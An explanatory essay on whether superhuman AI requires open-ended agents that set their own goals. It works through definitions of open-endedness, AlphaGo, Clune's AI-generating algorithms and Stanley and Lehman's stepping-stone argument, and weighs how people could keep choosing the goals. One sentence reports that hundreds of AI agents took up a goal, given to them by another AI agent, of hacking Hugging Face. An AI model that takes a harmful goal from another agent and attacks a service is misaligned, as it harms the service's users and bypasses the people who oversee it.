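# Does superhuman AI require open-ended agents that choose their own goals?

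## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI researchers disagree about whether superhuman AI requires agents that choose their own goals. Those who think it does usually start from biological evolution, which produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain without aiming at any of them. They argue that nobody can list in advance the steps that lead to a breakthrough, so a system must keep finding new problems for itself if it is to surpass people. Others reply that people can get the same result by choosing the goals, selecting the training tasks or steering the search.

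The answer matters for safety. If superhuman AI needs self-set goals (goals the agent chooses itself), then a rule that limits such goals also limits what the AI can do, and competing developers have a reason to drop the rule. If it does not, people can keep choosing the goals and lose little capability. Two papers give reasons for people to keep that choice. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of AI agents that support themselves economically, covers only agents whose developers fix the top-level objectives. It warns that agents that rewrote those objectives would raise different and poorly understood safety problems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that full autonomy is generally undesirable because the principal (the person or group for whom the agent acts) loses control.

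### Basic terms

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, defines superhuman AI, or ASI, as AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. The Go program AlphaGo doesn't meet this definition because it outplays the best humans at only one game. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring systems to be more capable than large organizations of people. The higher bar requires everything the lower one does, but it might also require self-set goals even if a system can meet the lower one without them.

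An agent is a system that acts independently in pursuit of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares a thermostat, which pursues a temperature; a chess engine, which pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead; and a human, who chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for decades.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) represents an agent's goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). The first part, z_g, is a compact description of what the agent should bring about. For an agent learning to build with simulated blocks, this could be target coordinates for the red block. The second part, R_g, is a function that measures progress, and might return 1 when the block is close enough to the target and 0 otherwise. An objective is any measure of success that a training procedure or a search is designed to increase,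 such as the height of the tallest tower.

A curriculum is the set of training tasks and their order, such as lifting a block, then stacking two, then building an arch. It is curated if people design or select the tasks, and automatic if an algorithm generates or orders them according to the learner's progress.

A stepping stone is an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, whether or not the two look alike. In *Is this machine playing?*, for example, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of an AI coding assistant on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left each there for thirty hours without a task. Almost all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard enough makes new cubes appear. Throwing a rock doesn't look like building, but it provides the extra cubes needed to build more than two five-cube towers. When the researchers later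 asked for as many of these towers as possible within an hour, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of 13 newcomers. After the researchers erased every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two.

Stepping stones are easy to lose. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that varies candidate solutions and selects among them. Stanley, Lehman and Soros, writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly, describe one whose objective is walking speed. It may produce a precursor of wings and discard it because the precursor doesn't increase walking speed.

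An open-ended system keeps producing artifacts that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. Artifacts can be anything the system produces, such as policies (ways of acting), proofs, designs or tasks. A program that scatters blocks at random isn't open-ended, because seeing past arrangements doesn't help the observer understand the next new one. Neither is a program that builds the same arch every day, since the arch is easy to learn but soon stops being new. Researchers still disagree on the formal definition, and *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) finds no existing definition rigorous and proposes its own.

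### Three claims that often travel together

The statement "superhuman AI must be open-ended" can mean any of these:

- The output claim: a superhuman system must keep producing artifacts that are new and learnable.
- The training claim: the process that creates the system must itself be open-ended, with a supply of new challenges that does not run out.
- The goal claim: the agent must choose its own goals.

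The goal claim would require people to give up the most, and it does not follow from the other two claims. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because its training kept producing policies that expert players found surprising and could learn from. Yet people had fixed its goal, winning at Go, before training began.

A system can choose its own goals without being open-ended. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent may keep picking goals from the same small set forever. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) reports something similar in a small language model that was allowed to propose its own programming tasks. Over many unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check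 for special kinds of number, all stock exercises from its training data. The freedom to choose tasks did not by itself produce novelty, though the model had not been trained to invent tasks and a stronger one might do better.

Some authors assert the goal claim outright. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) holds that an open-ended intelligence must be able to transform its own purposes, and includes this ability in its definition of the term. That is a choice of definition, and it remains to be shown whether an AI without this ability could outperform people at a wide range of tasks.

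Each of the three claims also comes in different strengths. A feature may be necessary for superhuman AI, part of the fastest route to it, or merely helpful. Writers easily shift from one strength to another. The O'Reilly essay suggests that open-endedness could be "a path to AI, or *the* path to AI", which are very different claims. Clune (2019) is more careful in *AI-GAs* and makes a claim about speed. Clune thinks it more likely than not that algorithms which generate their own learning environments will reach general AI before hand-built systems do, but calls this prediction highly uncertain and recommends work on both. Hughes and colleagues call open-ended output essential, but on training they say only that a fixed, pre-collected dataset is unlikely to be an efficient way to get there.

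The island experiment supports the weakest version of the claim. The newcomers in the comparison had spent no time on the island, so the towers show only that thirty hours of self-directed activity was better than no experience. Testing whether choosing the goals made the difference would require a third group that spent the same thirty hours on tasks set by people.

### Four degrees of goal autonomy

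Goal autonomy is how much of the choice of goals people leave to the system, and it is easily confused with independence in general. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role that remains for the user, which measures supervision. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), written for supply chains, has five levels, and people own the goal at all of them. As the levels rise, the agent takes over executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking down the goal, and finally interpreting it. An agent can therefore work alone for weeks without having any say in what the work is for.

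A scale for the present question has to track the goals themselves. Four degrees are enough:

| Degree | People choose | The system chooses | In the block world |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The goal and the steps | How to carry out each step | People ask for the red block here and the blue one on top |
| Two | The goal | The subgoals | People ask for an arch; the agent decides to build two pillars first |
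| Three | A domain or a standard of interest | Goals within it | People ask for structures unlike any so far; the agent settles on a spiral staircase |
| Four | Only the starting conditions | The goals and the standards | The agent takes up juggling and decides what counts as a catch |

A subgoal is an intermediate aim that an agent adopts to reach a goal it was given. The line between degrees two and three is blurry, and much of the dispute is about cases near it. An agent told to build an arch has few subgoals to choose, but one told to cure a disease must decide which questions to study, perhaps for years. It will choose nearly everything it does, although people chose the goal. Someone who says that superhuman AI must "set its own problems" may mean only that it must choose subgoals in this way.

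Degree four is better understood as a limit that agents can approach but not reach. Nachkov and colleagues note that an agent's goals are always constrained by its implementation and its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer. The juggling in the table is a real example from the island. One agent there reviewed its record of fifty juggling cycles, concluded that the catches had been too quick to be genuine, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. It chose both the activity and the standard for judging it, but its instructions described it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, which already gave it a very loose standard for what is interesting.

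Earlier scales have a similar top level. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reproduces Zeigler's 1990 scale, whose three levels run from achieving set objectives to developing one's own. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) separate systems that search under a fixed standard of success from systems that can revise the standard. In July 2026 they found no clear example of a general AI system at their highest level. That level requires more than degree four, because the system must also invent new concepts and reuse them across fields. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes current systems as mostly reactive, driven by prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions.

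### Who does the choosing

"The system" in the table includes both the agent and whatever trains it, and either can make the choice. A curriculum can be fully automatic while the agent chooses nothing. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (2020) defines the technique as a family of mechanisms that fit the learning situations to the learner's abilities, without specifying that the learner does the fitting. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early design in which a second model acts as teacher and picks the subtasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) presents a larger case, DeepMind's AdA. This agent works on whatever task it receives, while its training algorithm searches a vast pool of ready-made tasks for those at the edge of the agent's ability and keeps the most useful in an archive for further practice.

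Another AI can also choose an agent's goal. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to *Math for AI safety*, the goal came from another AI agent and not from any human, so most of the agents pursuing it had not chosen it themselves.

Agents that set their own goals are called "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". In the survey by Colas and colleagues, such an agent repeatedly picks a goal, acts, scores its own attempt and updates itself. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result as a self-made curriculum that moves from easy goals to hard ones. The full problem has four parts: learning how to represent goals, which goals are possible, which to try next, and how to measure success. Simple autotelic agents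 learn only which goal to try next, and their designers supply the rest. In the block world, the designers would define every goal as a set of block positions and write the success test, and the agent would pick the positions. Such an agent is at degree three, and it moves towards degree four as it takes over the other parts, above all the measure of success.

Whether a system counts as autotelic depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, an algorithm that, before each training episode, selects how to weigh outside rewards against internal rewards for exploring. Its creators treated the selector as separate from the agent. If the selector is counted as part of the agent, Agent57 is autotelic, even though its code is the same. Redrawing the boundary cannot make a system more capable, so the claim that superhuman AI must choose its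 own goals has to mean more than that the selector is inside the agent. The version of the claim that matters for safety is that people must give up choosing the goals, whichever part of the system then chooses them.

Agents can also have partial control over their goals. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish agents whose goals come from outside, autotelic agents, which generate their own goals, and "teachable" agents, which generate goals but let others influence them through instructions, demonstrations or feedback. All three can learn open-endedly under the definition Sigaud and colleagues use. They expect this to be harder for purely autonomous agents than for teachable ones, because purely autonomous agents have to discover every new goal without help.

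Only an argument that covers every possible route to superhuman AI can establish that self-set goals are necessary. Such an argument could be a derivation from the definition or a proof that all other methods fail. Successes by self-directed agents cannot establish it, however many there are. A single superhuman system whose goals people chose would refute the claim, but a system that is superhuman in only one domain would refute it only for that domain.

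## The argument from the definition of superhuman intelligence

Hughes and colleagues try to derive open-endedness from the meaning of "superhuman". Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Individuals and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
2. Superhuman AI, by definition, performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
3. Superhuman AI must therefore be open-ended.
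4. Training on a dataset that people collect in advance is unlikely to make a system open-ended.
5. The fastest route to superhuman AI is therefore a system that keeps generating and testing new knowledge as it learns.

Steps 1 to 3 are an argument for the output claim, and steps 4 and 5 for the training claim. Nothing in any step concerns who chooses the goals.

### The formal definition

In the definition that Hughes and colleagues propose, a system produces artifacts one after another: X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

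- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at time t, then however hard some future artifact is to predict, a later one is harder.
- **Learnability:** for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

Suppose the expected loss on artifact T, after seeing t artifacts, is T − t. An observer who has seen 10 artifacts has a loss of 2 on artifact 12 and a loss of 10 on artifact 20. The loss keeps rising for later artifacts, so the system is novel. If the observer sees five more artifacts, the loss on artifact 20 falls from 10 to 5, so the system is also learnable.

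If the system repeats artifact 100 forever, any value of T or t above 100 counts as 100 in the formula. The observer who stopped at 10 then has a loss of 90 on artifacts 100, 200 and 1,000,000. Later artifacts are no harder to predict than artifact 100, so novelty stops. An observer who has seen all 100 has a loss of zero and nothing left to learn.

Hughes and colleagues use two noisy televisions to explain why they require both novelty and learnability. One shows pure random static. The observer gradually learns that every pattern is equally likely, after which no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static is learnable but soon stops being novel. On the other, someone keeps switching to a new channel with its own arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch can surprise the observer, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so this television is novel but not learnable.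 The earlier definition by Sigaud and colleagues requires only that something new to the observer always comes later, so it allows more meaningless novelty.

The loss function also determines what counts as interesting. A research student who reads another lab's papers will probably ignore the font and try to predict the methods, so only surprises in the methods count.

No real system runs forever, so Hughes and colleagues also call a system "finitely" open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time limit. This version has to be read loosely, because if the harder-to-predict artifact must also arrive before the limit, the novelty condition always fails at the last artifact, which has nothing after it.

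### AlphaGo and the other test cases

Hughes and colleagues' main example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo. The policies it produced in training, largely by playing against itself, win with moves that professionals would rarely make. People who study the moves do better against the program, but further training produces policies that beat even those people. AdA also qualifies, but only for about a month of training, after which new abilities become rare. POET, which trains agents on terrains that an evolutionary algorithm keeps changing, qualifies until the agents can cross every terrain the algorithm can generate.

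Foundation models, the large models trained on broad datasets that underlie today's chatbots, are not open-ended, by the same reasoning Hughes and colleagues applied to the static. If a model can learn the patterns in a fixed dataset, so can an observer, who will then find nothing new in the model's output. Such a model may still seem open-ended to people because they cannot remember everything it has learned. Someone reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles would have the same impression until they began to forget the earlier ones.

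The definition concerns only how well an observer can predict artifacts, so AlphaGo can meet it with a goal that people set. Someone could therefore accept all five steps of the argument and still let people choose every goal.

A defender of the goal claim can reply that Go is a special case. Hughes and colleagues say that the rules of the game keep the search manageable, and that this kind of self-play cannot by itself produce science that combines ideas from distant fields. Perhaps no fixed goal can keep a system inventive across a domain as broad as science, but that is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

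In one mathematical example, learning never ends although the goal never changes. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* objects that novelty and learnability do not show that an agent is improving, since it could produce new, learnable policies forever without getting better at anything. The paper instead measures the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given average reward. It calls an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the information needed grows at a steady rate.

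The paper's example amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the agent's reward, and the amount is negative for roughly five in six switches. The agent chooses which switches to turn on and sees only a noisy total. An agent limited to the first M switches can never use more than M bits of information, one for each on-or-off choice. An agent that considers the whole row at once turns on countless untested switches, most of them bad. An agent that starts with a few switches and gradually considers more can improve forever.

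The agent's goal in this example is always to get more reward. Only the range of things it learns about expands, on a schedule the designer supplies. The model is very simple because turning on a switch never changes what the switches will do later. It proves that an agent with a fixed goal can keep learning endlessly, but it can't show whether a fixed goal would work as well in scientific research.

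Many researchers use "open-ended" to mean "without a fixed objective", which causes confusion. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition from Hughes and colleagues, but also describes open-ended systems as not optimizing a fixed, explicit objective. AlphaGo meets the definition even though it optimizes a fixed objective, winning at Go. *ROTATE* (2025), a training method that its developers present as open-ended under the same definition, also has a fixed objective. People designed it to teach agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

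Cao and Yang use a stricter standard. On their scale of four levels of autonomy, systems that improve their answers using a fixed verifier are on the second-lowest level. A verifier is a procedure for checking whether an answer is correct. AlphaGo is such a system, since the rules of Go determine who has won. Anyone who prefers this stricter standard has to defend step 3 again, because a system can outperform people without revising its own criteria for success.

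One formal theory goes further and defines intelligence as success at goals the agent is given. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a theoretical agent that earns the highest possible average reward across all tasks a computer could represent, with simpler tasks counting for more. Each task comes with its own reward, which the agent does not choose. AIXI explores only as far as exploring helps it earn that reward. No computer can run AIXI, so it is poor evidence about which practical methods will work. But an agent that is optimal by this measure never needs to set its own ultimate goals.

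### Does outperforming people require open-endedness?

Step 3 depends on the unstated assumption that superhuman AI must excel at making discoveries. A system that did every present-day job better than anyone and then never improved would count as superhuman, yet its work might eventually stop being surprising. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about AI-generating algorithms, the self-building systems that Clune proposes. If such an algorithm's objective were to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to be mistaken for a human in conversation, it would not need to produce anything new after succeeding.

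The best reply is that research is a task too, and that people would eventually overtake a system that could not do it. Genewein and colleagues note that human performance improves as technology makes people more capable. To set a fixed standard, they compare superhuman AI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A system that reliably outperformed such groups would have to make many discoveries.

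Step 3 is therefore much stronger at this higher bar than at the one Hughes and colleagues set. They require a system to outperform any human, but human knowledge has grown for thousands of years through the work of whole societies, not of any single person. But even the higher bar requires only a great deal of discovery, while the formal definition requires endless novelty.

Step 3 also does not specify who the observer is. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could not learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight could understand them but would find nothing new. The system is open-ended only for someone in between, such as an engineering student. Whether AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is open-ended also depends on the observer. A player who already knew the perfect strategy would never find it novel, and an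 average player would stop learning from it once its style became too strange.

Hughes and colleagues argue that whether a system is open-ended becomes an objective question once someone specifies the observer, and that researchers could test it by measuring how well people predict the system's next artifact. They also suggest, while leaving the question open, that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable explanation and favors the simpler ones.

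Specifying the observer causes a different problem. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers, and they concede that a system whose artifacts become too complex for people to learn from "would no longer be open-ended for human observers". But such a system could still outperform people at every task, perhaps by a wider margin than before. It would be superhuman without being open-ended for humans, which step 3 rules out if the observers are human.

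One way to defend this step is to note that learnability requires only better predictions, not full understanding. A doctor might get better at guessing which drugs an AI will propose without understanding the chemistry. Hughes and colleagues also suggest a weaker condition, that seeing more artifacts is unlikely to make predictions worse. This helps in some cases, but nothing guarantees that people will meet even this condition.

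The other way is to change the observer. Under the definition, an AI can observe its own work, and Hughes and colleagues expect that a superhuman system with a larger memory might find itself open-ended long after people had stopped finding it so. Step 3 then means only that superhuman AI must be open-ended for some observer, possibly just itself. This claim is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that the AI will produce artifacts people can learn from.

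Being open-ended also doesn't make a system reliably superhuman. Hughes and colleagues point out that other researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat re-creations of AlphaZero. So a system can produce a long series of novel, learnable policies and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit.

### From the finished system to its training

Hughes and colleagues judge AlphaGo's training to be open-ended, since the artifacts are the policies that appeared during it. When training ends, the program has one fixed policy. It still plays better than any human, but no new policies appear. Step 3, however, is about what a superhuman system does once it exists, such as writing proofs or designing drugs.

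Open-ended training can thus produce a system that is not open-ended. Conversely, a system might learn from a fixed dataset how to make discoveries and then keep making them. Hughes and colleagues do not deny this. They observe that if superhuman AI is ever built, it will have used a finite amount of data, so a sufficient dataset can exist, but they doubt that people could collect it efficiently in advance.

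Hughes and colleagues' best defense is that training and use cannot be separated in an open-ended system. To keep surprising an observer who is also learning, the system has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what the observer now expects. They therefore call open-endedness an "experiential" process. A system that adapts in this way is still learning, even if its developers say training is over.

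This is a good objection to a completely frozen system, but a system can adapt without changing the model itself. A language model also responds to its context, the text it is currently processing. Hughes and colleagues accept that context undermines their conclusion about foundation models, and that a model could in principle keep recombining ideas in an open-ended way if something external checked that the results were valid. Such a model could record its results, read them back and build on them after ordinary training had ended.

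### Why a fixed dataset might fall short

The case against fixed datasets is partly that there may not be enough data. Hughes and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers might soon run out of high-quality text and images. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, but think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate while acting in simulations and in the real world. Developers have already moved somewhat beyond purely imitating human text by adding reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts.

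The more serious complaint is that datasets contain few examples of people inventing things, which they would need in order to teach invention. Hughes and colleagues argue that people seldom keep a neat and complete record of how their ideas develop. Cao and Yang agree, noting that physics texts use the concept of entropy and mathematics texts use eigenvalues, but that training data rarely shows anyone inventing such concepts. A model therefore learns to use the concepts but gets little practice at recognizing when it needs a new one.

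But Cao and Yang's proposed remedy includes more data. They want examples that begin with problems existing concepts handle badly, introduce a new concept, and then show that it makes later problems easier. People could write such examples or reconstruct them from the history of science. So the complaint applies to existing datasets, but may not apply to every dataset people could make. Hughes and colleagues judge that collecting such data would be inefficient, but they don't estimate how much a model would need or what it would cost.

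Fixed data can also stay surprising for longer than the comparison with television static suggests. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that an input can determine an answer that is still hard to compute. For example, a large number determines its factors, but finding them may take an enormous amount of computing. An observer could therefore know a model's training data thoroughly and still be unable to predict what a long computation will derive from it.

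The same paper says a system can be open-ended in two ways. It can search more hypotheses and run longer programs on the evidence it has, or it can acquire new evidence through measurements and experiments. How much a fixed dataset limits a system therefore depends on the field. A mathematician can keep proving surprising theorems from the same few axioms, but a chemist who never runs another experiment will eventually stop making progress. Step 4 is thus weakest in mathematics and much more convincing in the experimental sciences.

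Training a model on its own output does not automatically solve the problem. *NOVA* (2026) analyzes models that generate candidate discoveries, keep those that pass a check, and retrain on them. If retraining never extends the range of results that the model has a realistic chance of producing, the model can't discover anything outside that range. Retraining can even narrow the search, because it makes the first results that pass the check more likely and untried alternatives less likely.

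People can help such a model by checking its results, adding ideas and guiding its search. *NOVA* gives guidance a special role because guidance can lead the model to valid results it could not reach before. The theorem does not show that only people can do this, and a system that ran new experiments might widen its own range. But it does describe a way to get past the limits of existing data while people direct the search. Rejecting fixed datasets is no reason to accept goals that a system sets for itself, because new data can also come from tasks that people write and experiments that people request.

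### What the paper says about goals and guidance

Hughes and colleagues sketch four overlapping paths to open-ended foundation models: reinforcement learning, self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary algorithms. They say the list is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. They discuss agents that set their own goals under reinforcement learning, and call them "a nuanced extension" of agents that explore and pursue rewards. They add that generating a sequence of goals can itself be an open-ended process and can give the agent open-ended experience. They never say that superhuman AI needs such agents.

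Hughes and colleagues take a firmer position on human guidance. They want people to steer open-ended systems towards knowledge that humanity can understand and benefit from, and they count this among the minimum requirements for any system worth building. This is partly because a system free to explore all of mathematics or all possible proteins might spend its time on obscure theorems and useless proteins.

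They also admit that nobody yet knows how to provide this guidance. Open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective for people to adjust, and they are unpredictable by design. People could pick which artifacts the system develops further, but the system would also have to point out unexpected and important artifacts to them. Hughes and colleagues call it an open problem to direct such a system towards any objective while keeping it open-ended.

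If developers could not combine open-endedness with control over the goals in broad domains, they would have to choose between them. That could support the claim that superhuman AI requires agents that choose their own goals, which the definition alone does not support. AlphaGo shows that the two can be combined in a single game, which is encouraging but does not settle whether they can be combined in broad domains.

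Sheth and colleagues suggest partial measures. Without specifying a final goal, people could filter which artifacts a system builds on or limit how much each artifact may differ from the last. They warn that human review is hard to scale, and they argue that speed, novelty and safety trade off so that improving any two makes the third worse. They give examples of this trade-off but do not prove it. If they are right, guiding a system safely means giving up some speed or novelty, and how much depends partly on whether people can recognize a promising intermediate result.

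## The argument that intermediate steps cannot be foreseen

Guiding a search means deciding which intermediate results deserve more work. The obvious method is to keep whatever comes closest to the goal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the AI researchers Stanley and Lehman (2015) argue that this method fails for almost every ambitious goal, because the results that lead to such a goal rarely resemble it. If they are right, nobody can list the steps to superhuman AI in advance and then work through them. Concluding from this that the AI must choose its own goals requires a further premise.

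### Why distant goals mislead

Stanley often illustrates this argument with the computer. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, he imagines going back 5,000 years and telling the cleverest people alive to build one. They would fail, because nobody had discovered electricity or had any reason to think a computer needed it. They would also abandon their other work, some of which might have led towards computers. Yet computers eventually appeared, after thousands of years in which hardly anyone was trying to make one. The vacuum tube, for example, began as a detector of radio signals. ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, later used more than 18,000 of them, according to a 2026 *Review Essay* on the book.

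An objective is sparse if almost everything a search tries scores zero. Clune borrows Stanley and Lehman's example of breeding bacteria into intelligent beings by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, and so would its descendants for billions of years, until one was roughly as intelligent as a human child. Until then, the scores would not show which lineages were promising. Humans descend from flatworms whose symmetrical bodies turned out to be useful for intelligence, according to *Review Essay*, but a flatworm would also have scored zero.

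A deceptive objective is worse, because it gives the wrong signal. Stanley and Lehman's standard example is a maze robot that can measure only its distance from the exit. The robot gets closer until it hits a dead end, where the only way out starts with moving away from the exit.

Clune finds the same pattern in technology. Engineers rewarded for heating food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came from work on radar. *Review Essay* recounts the legend that Percy Spencer was building magnetrons, the tubes that generate microwaves for radar, when a candy bar melted in his pocket.

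In the maze, an agent fails if it judges every move by a single score, but it can stop doing that and still keep the exit as its goal. Rutt, the podcast's host, pointed out that a robot can solve mazes by marking where it has been and turning back when it returns to the same junction. A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* suggested A*, a route-finding algorithm that can return to a path it had earlier ranked lower. Stanley replied to Rutt that the maze is only a metaphor for problems where nobody knows how the space of possibilities is laid out. That is fair, but it shifts the argument from goals to knowledge, since a goal helps less when the searcher knows less about the space.

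Stanley told The Jim Rutt Show that objectives do work when the goal is about one stepping stone away. Someone who wants lunch should go to the refrigerator, and a company can plan the next version of its software. Rutt, a former entrepreneur, thought people could plan a few stones ahead, but neither he nor Stanley thought people could plan the whole route to a cure for cancer.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

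Clune applies this reasoning to the creation of AI. Clune wrote in 2019 that most researchers were following a "manual" path, in which they would first discover the building blocks of intelligence and then combine them into one machine. Clune lists dozens of candidate blocks, from methods of processing images to the ability to model other minds, and calls the list far from complete. The few serious attempts to combine blocks had used about six to thirteen of them.

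The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn as much of this as possible by itself. It rests on three pillars:

- **Architectures:** an algorithm searches for the structure of the neural network.
- **Learning algorithms:** an algorithm discovers how the network should learn.
- **Environments:** an algorithm generates the training tasks and puts them in a useful order.

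Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and least studied. Even the theoretical agent AIXI needs someone to supply an environment. Self-play supplies new opponents but leaves the environment unchanged, and Clune argues that no amount of playing Go will teach a program to drive or write poetry.

Clune describes two ways to generate environments. In one, the target-task approach, people name the skill they want and an algorithm generates training that leads to it. Clune and colleagues tried this on recognizing handwritten digits. One network invented training images for a second network, and the researchers adjusted the image-making network according to how well the second network read real digits after training. A person would not recognize the invented images as digits, but the second network learned from them four times faster than from real ones. Clune expects the approach to work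 when the learner already has most of the skill, and to fail for something as distant as general AI, where performance on the target would give training too little guidance or misleading guidance.

Clune therefore favors the open-ended approach for general AI, which he defines loosely as AI at least as smart as humans. An algorithm would keep producing new challenges, along with agents that can meet them, until general AI emerged as the solution to one of them. Clune models this on the way living things create opportunities for one another. Gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, which in turn created one for the microbes inside them. Nobody would have to define or measure intelligence in advance, because people would recognize it when they saw it.

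Such an algorithm needs a way of describing environments that doesn't rule out the important ones. POET, which Clune helped to develop, could only vary terrain, so it could never have produced a door or a game of chess. Clune calls a description language "Darwin Complete" if it can express every possible learning environment. Certain neural networks qualify in theory because they can carry out any computation. But the space of possible environments is then enormous, and Clune concedes that it may be too large to search. Researchers might have to limit the search to environments that obey something like real physics.

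A generator that can produce anything also needs a reward that determines which environments it produces. Clune calls the choice of this reward a wide open question. Rewarding the generator for making agents more intelligent would bring back the IQ test and its problems. Clune's most promising suggestion is to reward an environment if it meets two conditions. Agents from earlier environments must learn it faster than agents that start from scratch, and it must be hard enough to teach them something but not so hard that they learn nothing. For example, a world with ladders would qualify if an agent that can already climb stairs mastered it in two hours and an untrained agent needed ten. A world of arbitrary symbols would fail because earlier experience wouldn't help agents learn it. Even this rule might generate endless worlds unrelated to human concerns, and Clune leaves open how to prevent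 that.

Clune tentatively forecasts that the AI-GA path will probably be faster than the manual one, but this forecast depends heavily on computing power. The manual path needs less computing power, which is an advantage while it is scarce. Clune would be far more confident in AI-GAs if vastly more were available immediately.

It is also hard to judge whether the forecast was right. Clune allows that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, but says that a system that learned everything from a few simple principles would look more like an AI-GA. Large language models fit neither description neatly, because people designed the networks and their training objective, but the models learned most of their skills from human-written text.

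Clune's main evidence for the forecast is that learned systems keep replacing hand-designed ones. In computer vision, researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own detectors overtook them. Later, algorithms that search for network structures set records on two standard image-recognition tests. But people chose the goals and the tests in each case. The trend shows machines taking over the design of methods, which is little evidence that they will also take over the choice of goals.

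### From unforeseeable steps to self-chosen goals

If nobody can list the steps in advance, someone or something has to choose them as results come in, but it need not be the agent that does the work. In the experiment with invented digits, people chose the goal even though no person could have listed the training images. But that was a small problem with a clear measure of success, and it is still unclear what could choose the steps in a field like medicine or physics.

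People could choose which intermediate steps to pursue. They did so in Stanley's own best example, Picbreeder, the website that gave rise to Stanley's doubts about objectives. Visitors bred pictures there and came across butterflies, cars and a skull that they had not been looking for. The software produced the variations, but people decided which pictures to breed from. Stanley trusts this kind of judgement, and told Jim O'Shaughnessy in *The Trap of the Objective* (2025) that people draw on everything they have experienced when they judge whether something is interesting, whereas they have very little to draw on when they make a judgement about a distant goal.

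Companies can work this way too. X, a company that develops ambitious technologies, cites Stanley and Lehman when describing its method. It keeps the broad aim of solving some of the world's most pressing problems, drops weak ideas early, and settles on an engineering plan only after a concept has changed several times. X believes this often produces better results, although it offers no comparison with projects it planned from the start.

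A fixed rule can also select the intermediate steps. Biological evolution keeps whatever survives and reproduces, and it produced human intelligence without any organism setting out to become intelligent. Clune's proposed reward for the environment generator would be another such rule. In that design, the generator also writes the reward function for each environment, so the agents in training would receive all their goals from outside. Clune's argument, if it works, therefore supports open-ended training, but an AI-GA could succeed without containing an agent that chose its own goals.

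The argument that unforeseeable steps require agents to set their own goals also needs the premise that people, fixed rules and models of human judgement all choose too badly or too slowly for a system to become superhuman. The strongest support for this premise is that human attention and imagination are limited. Clune notes that the speed of building training environments by hand is limited by the builders' time, intelligence and understanding of each AI learner. Reviewing results also takes time. If a system produces 10,000 candidate results a day and a person needs six minutes to assess each one, reviewing them all will require 125 people working eight-hour days.

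Imagination is the harder limit, because adding staff won't remove it. If a sense of what is interesting comes from experience, as Stanley says, then a system with far more experience of some new branch of mathematics than any mathematician should develop a better sense of what is interesting there. People steering that system might keep discarding its best stepping stones because they don't recognize their value, just as someone selecting organisms by IQ test would have discarded the flatworm.

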